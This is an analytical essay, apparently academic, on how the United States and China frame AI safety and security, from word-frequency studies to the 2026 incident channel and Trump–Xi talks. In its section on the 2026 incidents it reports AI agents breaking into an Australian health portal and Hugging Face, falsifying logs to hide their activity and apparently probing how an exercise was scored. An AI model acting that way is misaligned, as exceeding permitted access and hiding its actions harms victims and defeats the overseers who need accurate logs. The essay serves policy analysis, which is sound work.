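| Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* | 14 (93%) | 128 (95%) |
| Number that chance would predict | About 2 | About 50 |
| Score | 0.383 | 0.242 |

The chance figures follow from the published scores, which imply that *anquan* appears in about 37 per cent of the Chinese windows and "safety" in about 14 per cent of the American ones. Because *anquan* is so common, it appears near almost every other word, and the formula lowers those words' scores to account for this. For example, the Chinese term for rights and interests scores only 0.225, even though it always appears near *anquan*.

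The American result also rests on very little text. A word that occurs once stays inside the moving window for 15 steps. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, so each apparently occurs once in the whole American collection. If one sentence had listed different virtues, the main finding could have changed. The Chinese word for stability seems to occur about nine times, which is better but still few.

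The windows may not cover comparable amounts of text. The American scores imply only about 2,000 windows, and the 49 American terms in the study's appendix occur more than 1,900 times in total. Guo and Zhang presumably removed most ordinary words before counting, so a 15-term window could span several sentences. In the Chinese texts, the terms in the appendix make up only about a third of the total, so a Chinese window probably covered a shorter passage.

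The choice of documents also limits what Guo and Zhang's result can show. The only American document they name is Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, two-thirds of the way through the period they cover. The 49 frequent American terms include "automated system", "right", "privacy" and "discrimination", but none refers to China, the military or an adversary. Those words may not have been among the terms they counted. Either way, the result is weak evidence about the defence officials whose talk of adversaries Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recorded, and Chinese officials have more reason to listen to them than to any other Americans.

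The Chinese word for stability, *wending*, is also ambiguous. Officials use it for a society without unrest, while engineers use it for a power grid or server that runs steadily, a sense close to "reliability". A count of neighbouring words cannot separate the two senses. Testing scores almost as highly as stability, which suggests that Chinese officials connect *anquan* with technical checks as well as public order.

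Some of the more common words give firmer evidence. The Chinese word for society appears with *anquan* in 357 windows, and "harm" appears with "safety" in 147 windows in the American texts. Their scores are modest, at 0.189 and 0.182, but neither depends on a single sentence. These results are consistent with a milder version of the conclusion, that American texts on safety focus on particular harms and Chinese ones focus more on society as a whole.

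Guo and Zhang make a much stronger claim, that the three governments are regulating different things under one name, which they call "structural incommensurability". They think technical adjustments cannot bring the rules into line. They also say the difference undermines accounts of AI politics based on rivalry, because the rivals are not competing over the same object. That does not follow, since two governments can mean different things by "safety" and still compete for the same chips.

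Cooperation on accidents also requires less than they suppose. The two sides would have to agree only on which events to report, as with the naval rules of 1972. Engineers in both countries could check whether an agent had kept running after its operator ordered it to stop, whatever their governments meant by "safety". A joint promise to keep AI "safe" would be much more vulnerable to the problem Guo and Zhang describe.

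Guo and Zhang's study also covers only what officials wrote, a limit that matters more for securitization than for regulation. They acknowledge that enforcement may differ from the texts, and their counts don't show how anybody understood the texts.

### An audience that has to be mobilized

Chinese leaders were presenting AI as a security matter years before chatbots became widely known. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) analysed official language and argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize four audiences: local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He traced this to old anxieties about China's technology, the Party's concern for the security of its own rule, and tensions with other great powers.

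In the textbook case of securitization, a government needs its audience's acceptance because it wants to break normal rules. The Chinese government has less need of permission, but it needs provincial officials to fund laboratories and needs companies to build what it wants. Their acceptance would show in budgets and business plans more than in a vote, so an analyst would have trouble telling whether a company believed the warning or only wanted the subsidy.

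The danger in the language Zeng studied concerned China's position and the Party's much more than the possibility that AI might escape control, so this would be securitization without a focus on accidents. He thought the policy could damage the industry it was meant to help by turning it inward and towards techno-nationalism.

ChatGPT sharpened the same worries. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to ideology and the regime. They responded with rules on generative AI intended to preserve stability at home. Chinese officials saw a security problem in an American company's product release even though it involved no attack or malfunction.

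Whether a securitizing move succeeds also depends partly on what its audience already thinks of as dangerous. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, a commentary, contrasts American images of dystopia and lost human agency with a Chinese outlook shaped by memories of poverty and national humiliation. This is a very broad generalization about two large populations, but if it is even partly true, a warning that AI is moving too fast will sound different in the two countries. It may remind Americans of films about machines and Chinese listeners of what happened the last time their country fell behind.

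### Loss of control in Chinese official language

Chinese officials talk about AI accidents more than they used to. The standards document with two English titles comes from Technical Committee 260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. They see in it growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The document sorts risks by type, grades them by level and sets out measures for each stage of a system's life, which looks like risk politics in Corry's sense.

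Xi went further in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for AI to always remain under human control and for officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same passage, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Taken at face value, his remarks are close to the accident framing because the danger is to humanity, he names no enemy in the passage on control, and most of the measures are ordinary.

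In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control that was specific to AI. When he raised the subject in January, he was discussing future technologies in general. She advises caution about what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to use human control in a wider sense that included preserving human judgment and power. Arcesati sees a hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves, because Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, but she does not think the speech shows that he shares the worries of the international AI safety community.

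Another contributor to the forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged behind, Chinese decision-makers could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem, but they no longer can now that their own are approaching the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. If she is right about the cause, the accident framing has better prospects in China, because a government with powerful models of its own has to fear accidents of its own. The Soviet navy similarly became interested in rules once it had inexperienced captains at sea.

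Two months after the speech, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI that sounded quite different. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he warned that adversaries could use AI to threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security". He wrote about deepfakes, foreign espionage and software that finds and exploits flaws in other systems. Bloomberg reports that he also emphasized safety, but saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as sources of new cyber risks.

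Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, which relays the *Financial Times*, describes the article as the ministry's first public statement on AI. It reports that the ministry did not warn of human extinction there or ask Chinese companies to slow down. Until then, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had usually led the public discussion and kept it to regulatory and technical matters.

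| Question | Xi's passages on control | Chen's article, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who is said to be threatened? | Humanity | China's political system and critical infrastructure |
| Does anyone name an enemy? | No | Yes, "hostile forces" and foreign intelligence agencies |
| Who handles the issue? | Lawmakers, regulators and international bodies | The state, with its intelligence minister setting out the danger |
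| By what measures? | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | A comprehensive system of risk prevention and control |

The last row is less divided than the others. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted the system to ensure AI's "healthy and orderly development". Chen, a spy chief, was asking for better risk management, not emergency rule. But he heads an organization that can work in secret, and describing AI as a "risk" would not prevent that.

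Accidents and enemies do not fall to entirely separate institutions in China. The Cyberspace Administration manages the magazine that published Chen's article, and it also presented the standards document during a national cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator keeps its influence over AI through the committee's annual updates. The regulator also polices online speech, so an engineer who reports a model's fault to it is reporting to an office that also cares whether the model criticizes the Party.

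In China, standards experts treat loss of control as a technical risk, and Xi has given them a public reason to continue. But it is close enough to state security that officials can reclassify it as a state security matter without changing the word they use. American defence officials can also recast an accident as a security matter, but they have to change "safety" to "security", and people may notice the change.

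The split within each government may matter as much as the difference between the two. A Chinese and an American standards engineer could probably agree on how to test whether an AI agent accepts a shutdown command. Each might find it harder to persuade intelligence officers in their own government that a foreign AI agent's failure was accidental.

### Knowing the system yourself

Whether those officers can be persuaded may depend on how much first-hand knowledge of the system anyone in the room has. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that people without direct experience will resist claims of threat less. This prediction draws on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think about near things in concrete detail, and about things that are distant in time, space or social life, or that may never happen, in simple and abstract terms. Someone who uses a customer-service program every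 day knows that it confuses two branches of the same bank, while a person who has only heard of a secret Chinese military model can think about it only in terms of China.

Antonio Max divides advanced AI into commercial systems and state systems for defence and intelligence. Commercial systems have many users, engineers and regulators who deal with one another directly, so they can weigh frightening claims against what they already know. Few people see the state systems. Max adds that securitization becomes easier as capabilities come closer to giving a real military advantage, and when a rivalry has already made people ready to believe the worst.

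If he is right, the modest version of the accident framing should do best with familiar products. The translator David Cowhig reports in *2026* (2026) that more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by the middle of 2026. They have seen AI make mistakes, and most presumably did not suspect a foreign plot. American engineers can also download Chinese open models and look for faults. But neither country's engineers can test the other's military systems, where an accident would be most dangerous and an innocent explanation hardest to believe.

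Two kinds of evidence count against a simple version of the prediction. First, some of the people who warn most urgently about loss of control, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, know the technology extremely well. Experience evidently does not always make people calmer, and for some it is the reason for their alarm. Second, in Max's own example of a successful securitization, the American government restricted advanced chip exports to China in October 2022 even though the chip companies had long experience of selling to Chinese customers. Direct experience protects an issue from securitization only if the people who have it are also the audience whose acceptance counts.

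Max also expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive conflict over military AI, though he doubts that it would ease the conflict. He takes the idea from a 2020 study, which found that the EU and Russia kept trading energy after their political relations collapsed, and he calls that arrangement a stable equilibrium. By the time he wrote, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and European governments had sharply cut their imports of Russian gas. The example now suggests that everyday cooperation can continue for years after political relations break down and then end quickly in a war.

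He presents all this as a framework for others to test, and one of the open questions he lists is whether psychological distance affects how decision-makers perceive AI risk.

### How one could find out

A survey experiment would measure how audiences respond, which counting words in policy documents and reasoning from psychology do not. Researchers could describe the same event to everyone, such as an AI agent shutting down a port, and randomly assign each person an account that presents it as an accident that could happen in any country, a threat from the rival, or a reason to win the race. Any difference in the average answers between the groups would then be an effect of the account.

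The questions would matter as much as the accounts. Asking only how worried people are would reveal very little, since fear of accidents can itself make someone want to race. The survey would also need to ask whether respondents supported sharing incident reports with the rival, giving the government emergency powers, and speeding up their own country's programme. If the accident account increased support for sharing and reduced support for emergency powers, it would be working as its supporters hope. If it mainly increased support for speeding up, that would be absorption.

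A survey of ordinary citizens would not reach the officials who would decide, and people in China may be careful about what they say on national security. Surveying engineers and junior officials would be harder but more useful. In either case, the researchers would need two Chinese translations of the accident account, one that called the failure a problem of *anquan* and one that called it a *shigu*, because the choice of word might change the answers.

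## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to US–China politics

The events of 2026 came fairly close to such an experiment, though nobody has run one. AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. Within months, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Over the same months, the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models and then made advanced chips harder for China to obtain.

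The incidents leave one large gap as a test of the accident framing, because neither Washington nor Beijing had to decide whether to believe the other's claim that an intrusion was unintended. The agents got into a software platform, an Australian government portal and some US government websites, but apparently not into anything Chinese.

### Two intrusions and what people called them

In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

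In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a Reuters account relayed by VOA, this happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

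Both intrusions fit the accident framing, since nobody at OpenAI wanted them and the company had failed to control its own systems. But people rarely described them that way. OpenAI used "incident" in the title of its report on Hugging Face. Australia said an agent had "breached" its portal, in VOA's paraphrase. Journalists were blunter. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* calls the Hugging Face case a "hack", *Fortune* had "rogue AI attack" in a headline, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* describes the Australian and American government sites as "invaded" (translated from Portuguese).

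"Accident" is an awkward word for what happens when a system covers its tracks, but the harsher words did not point to a hostile state. A reader of the *Fortune* headline would learn that a machine had carried out an attack. As critics of the word "accident" had predicted, the AI took the place of the human enemy.

The victims' identities probably made it easier to leave foreign governments out. Australia is an American ally, and Hugging Face is based in New York.

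The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had broken into a platform in Shanghai instead, Chinese investigators would have spent a week looking at a coordinated attack by American software, with falsified logs. An American official who answered a call from Beijing could honestly have said only that he knew nothing about it, and Beijing could not have told from that answer whether he was lying.

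### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Before either intrusion, Trump and Xi had agreed to talk about AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework".

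At home, each side explained the talks in terms of who was ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. Because the United States was ahead, he said, it could set out its own practices and values and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

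On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, who leads China's economic diplomacy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that this could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thought its great merit was that the two sides didn't have to trust each other first, only admit that they shared vulnerabilities. The US and Soviet naval officers who negotiated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement started from much the same admission.

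Five days later the presidents agreed to a dialogue and a channel, and each government published its own account. China's account is the seventh of eight items in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The US account is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the fact sheet's wording on AI.

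The American and Chinese accounts mostly match. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says that both leaders agreed to use it, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The American passage appears under a heading about making the world safer for Americans, a narrower aim than making it safer for everyone.

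Neither version limits what the channel covers, whereas Bessent's proposal had limited it to incidents that threaten national security. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, or deliberate attacks that use AI. The word "incident" helped because it covers all of these, so two governments can agree to a channel without first deciding whether they fear accidents or attacks more.

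Trump and Xi disagreed in public about what the dialogue was for. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, then warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the day Stan's report appeared, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

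### An alarm that nobody has set

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

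A week later, according to EconoTimes, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had not announced a date for the dialogue either. On 19 November Veja reported that the two sides were due to settle the channel's details in the coming days. Accounts of that week's summit in Shenzhen describe a conversation between two presidents, so it remains unclear whether the dialogue met in November. The accounts mention no alert threshold, and none is public.

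The threshold determines whether the channel would have been any use in 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

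| Possible trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No, because the portal is Australian |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Probably not |
| A threat to national security (Bessent's proposal) | Depends on who decides | Depends on who decides |

Triolo's trigger would prompt an alert about an intrusion before anyone was hurt, but it could also produce more alerts than either government wanted to send. Chan's would keep the line free for emergencies but exclude the near misses that accident investigators value most. The third trigger is the vaguest and the only one that an American official is known to have proposed.

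Even a clear threshold would not be enough. Triolo points out that each government would first need a law or rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the reports. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told the Straits Times that the private sector was what was missing.

Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have also worked poorly. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack.

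### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in several ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

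These are different promises. If a general orders a strike on an airfield and lets an AI system choose the targets for the next six hours, he has kept the last promise, because a human launched the operation, but he has broken the first one hundreds of times. Much of the military use of AI likewise keeps the last promise and breaks the first.

VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) puts Bessent's account beside one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's but does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have reported a private conversation accurately, or he may have made a general remark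 by Xi sound firmer than it was.

The two countries had already put a narrower promise in writing. In November 2024, according to a White House statement, Xi and President Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese government's summary made the same point. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but anyone trying to hold either government to it could quote only a television interview.

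Neither military is moving away from autonomy. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress had not passed them by the Shenzhen meeting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations, leaving humans involved only in name.

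A rule about human control is still a rule about accidents, because it guards against an unintended war but leaves both governments free to prepare for a deliberate one.

### The race in the same months

On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of copying US models. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to American systems since at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens, the units of text a model produces. A company can train its own model on this output, a method called distillation. The agencies added that this may have happened "with Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

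At an event in Washington that same day, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that America's huge defence budget would be no protection. Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, suggests he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

This is an almost textbook securitizing move, and it offers continued AI development as the way out. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as adding that "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Trump had warned only days earlier that public opposition to data centres was growing, so at least some of the audience that needed to accept the claim had not yet done so.

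Even people who wanted AI companies to slow down used the language of rivalry. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a safety slowdown but also warned that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Beijing said it took AI safety seriously but objected to measures that might stop it catching up. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told the Straits Times that China sees America's wish to widen its lead as the main problem.

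Some Chinese commentators said the threat came from the United States. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accused the United States of militarizing AI and said that China would never allow any country to dominate it. Gao is not a government minister, so his remarks are weaker evidence of Chinese policy than Bessent's are of American policy.

The American government also acted. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", *Gizmodo* reported. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said it was ordering few.

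### The four questions, asked twice

The talks and the race give almost opposite answers to the first three questions.

| Question | Incident talks | The race |
|---|---|---|
| Who is said to be threatened? | Both countries and, in Xi's remarks, people in general | The American nation or, for Gao, countries that the United States might dominate |
| Does anyone name an enemy? | No | Yes: China and its AI companies, or American dominance |
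| Who handles the issue? | Treasury and economic officials, foreign ministries and the two presidents | Intelligence and security agencies, the Commerce Department |
| By what measures? | Talks, alerts and an exchange of testing methods | Public accusations, chip licences and limits on rented computing |

The fourth row is less divided than the speeches suggest. Bessent spoke in terms of survival, but the measures were mostly those of a hard trade dispute. Export licences and public accusations do not require emergency powers, and an American official who believed survival was at stake might be expected to do something more drastic than issue an export rule.

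The lack of exceptional measures in the talks shows little, because there were hardly any measures at all. The two governments had agreed to speak to each other but had not published the rules for doing so.

The answers to the third question could still change. Neither side's talks are led by a soldier or spy, which is unusual for a subject that both governments connect with war. China's foreign ministry also listed a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries separately from the AI channel. But someone has to answer calls on that channel, and if Clayton's force took over the American end, Chinese officials would be reporting their AI failures to the head of US intelligence, which they might reasonably want to avoid.

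### What the incidents caused and what only followed them

The American and Chinese presidents agreed on a dialogue in May 2026, before the Medicare intrusion in June and the one at Hugging Face in July, so alarm over these incidents with American agents does not explain the agreement. On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for official talks. That was only a day after OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible for the July attack, and diplomats do not plan talks that quickly.

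The incidents also do not explain the rivalry. American agencies said the copying they complained of had begun by late 2024. Washington had restricted chip sales to China for years, and the new limits in November came during a spying controversy around Nvidia that was unrelated to runaway agents. The Shenzhen understanding also had a precedent in the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

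The incident channel is the most plausible effect of the 2026 incidents. Reports of the May meeting mention a dialogue but no alert system, and by September an alert system was the main American proposal. Bessent also said that future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to private groups. The summer's news about Hugging Face could explain why he included uncontrollable agents.

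A rival explanation is that AI systems had become much better at breaking into computers. In May the US Treasury was already working with the country's 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software, and Bessent was predicting more sudden gains like that of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such gains would make an alert system more attractive and incidents more likely, so the channel could have followed the incidents without resulting from them. Neither government's account of the September agreement mentions Hugging Face or the Medicare portal.

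Draft proposals from before July would help settle how much difference the incidents made. If American officials were already planning an alert system in June, the incidents added little beyond urgency. If the idea first appears in an August memo, they probably mattered a good deal.

The incidents did at least make the case for a hotline harder to dismiss. Officials who asked for one before July had to describe a future in which agents acted on their own, but afterwards they could cite the date and victim of a real incident.

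### Which account fits best

The September agreement was routine, which is some evidence for the view that the accident framing returns AI to ordinary politics. Officials listed AI incidents alongside drug enforcement and pandas. The talks survived the accusations of 8 September and the chip limits of 16 November, much as the naval talks had survived the invasion of Afghanistan. After Shenzhen, Trump said that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He was weighing safety against money, as people do with ordinary political issues.

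This account does not easily explain how little changed. The two countries had never treated accidental AI intrusions as a threat between them, as they had chips and military models, so handling the intrusions through diplomacy took nothing out of security politics. Trump may also have wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" more to avoid regulation than to replace threats with rules. The outcome resembles a very early stage of what Hansen calls stabilization, a form of desecuritization. Unlike the 1972 naval agreement, the AI channel did not yet have any published rules.

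The second possibility is that AI remained a security issue, but the focus moved to shared risks. Xi's repeated appeals to human control and Bessent's remarks about uncontrollable agents and testing before release fit this well. Both governments also have a selfish reason to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals.

The American side rarely described AI's risks as risks to humanity. The White House promised to make Americans safer, and Kratsios ruled out global governance. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". A few Americans did speak about humanity as a whole. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November about humanity losing control, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a ban on superintelligence. But they were not negotiating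 with China. At most, the two governments described some of the same risks, and only China's regularly described them as risks to humanity.

The case for absorption rests largely on Bessent, who proposed the alert system and also gave the most alarming speeches about China. Frudd quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November, after praising the Shenzhen understanding, that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Four months earlier, the most famous AI attack of the year had come from one of those laboratories. He may have been thinking only of criminals who use Chinese models, but his remark turned a danger that American companies had just demonstrated into a reason for those companies to go faster.

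Absorption explains that remark better than the other two accounts. It explains the alert system poorly, because a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to offer its rival prompt notice of its own failures. It also overstates how much talk of accidents drove the race. The agencies accused Chinese firms of theft, and Bessent's warning about the day after tomorrow concerned a Chinese victory; neither was about carelessness or losing control of AI. American officials already had enough reasons to compete with China before the Hugging Face incident.

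When asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, Bessent told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" things. Most of what the two governments did in 2026 fits that distinction. They began to treat certain accidents as a shared problem while still competing over the technology that causes them. This separation probably helped the talks survive the autumn, but it also meant that neither government had to consider whether the race was making the accidents more likely.
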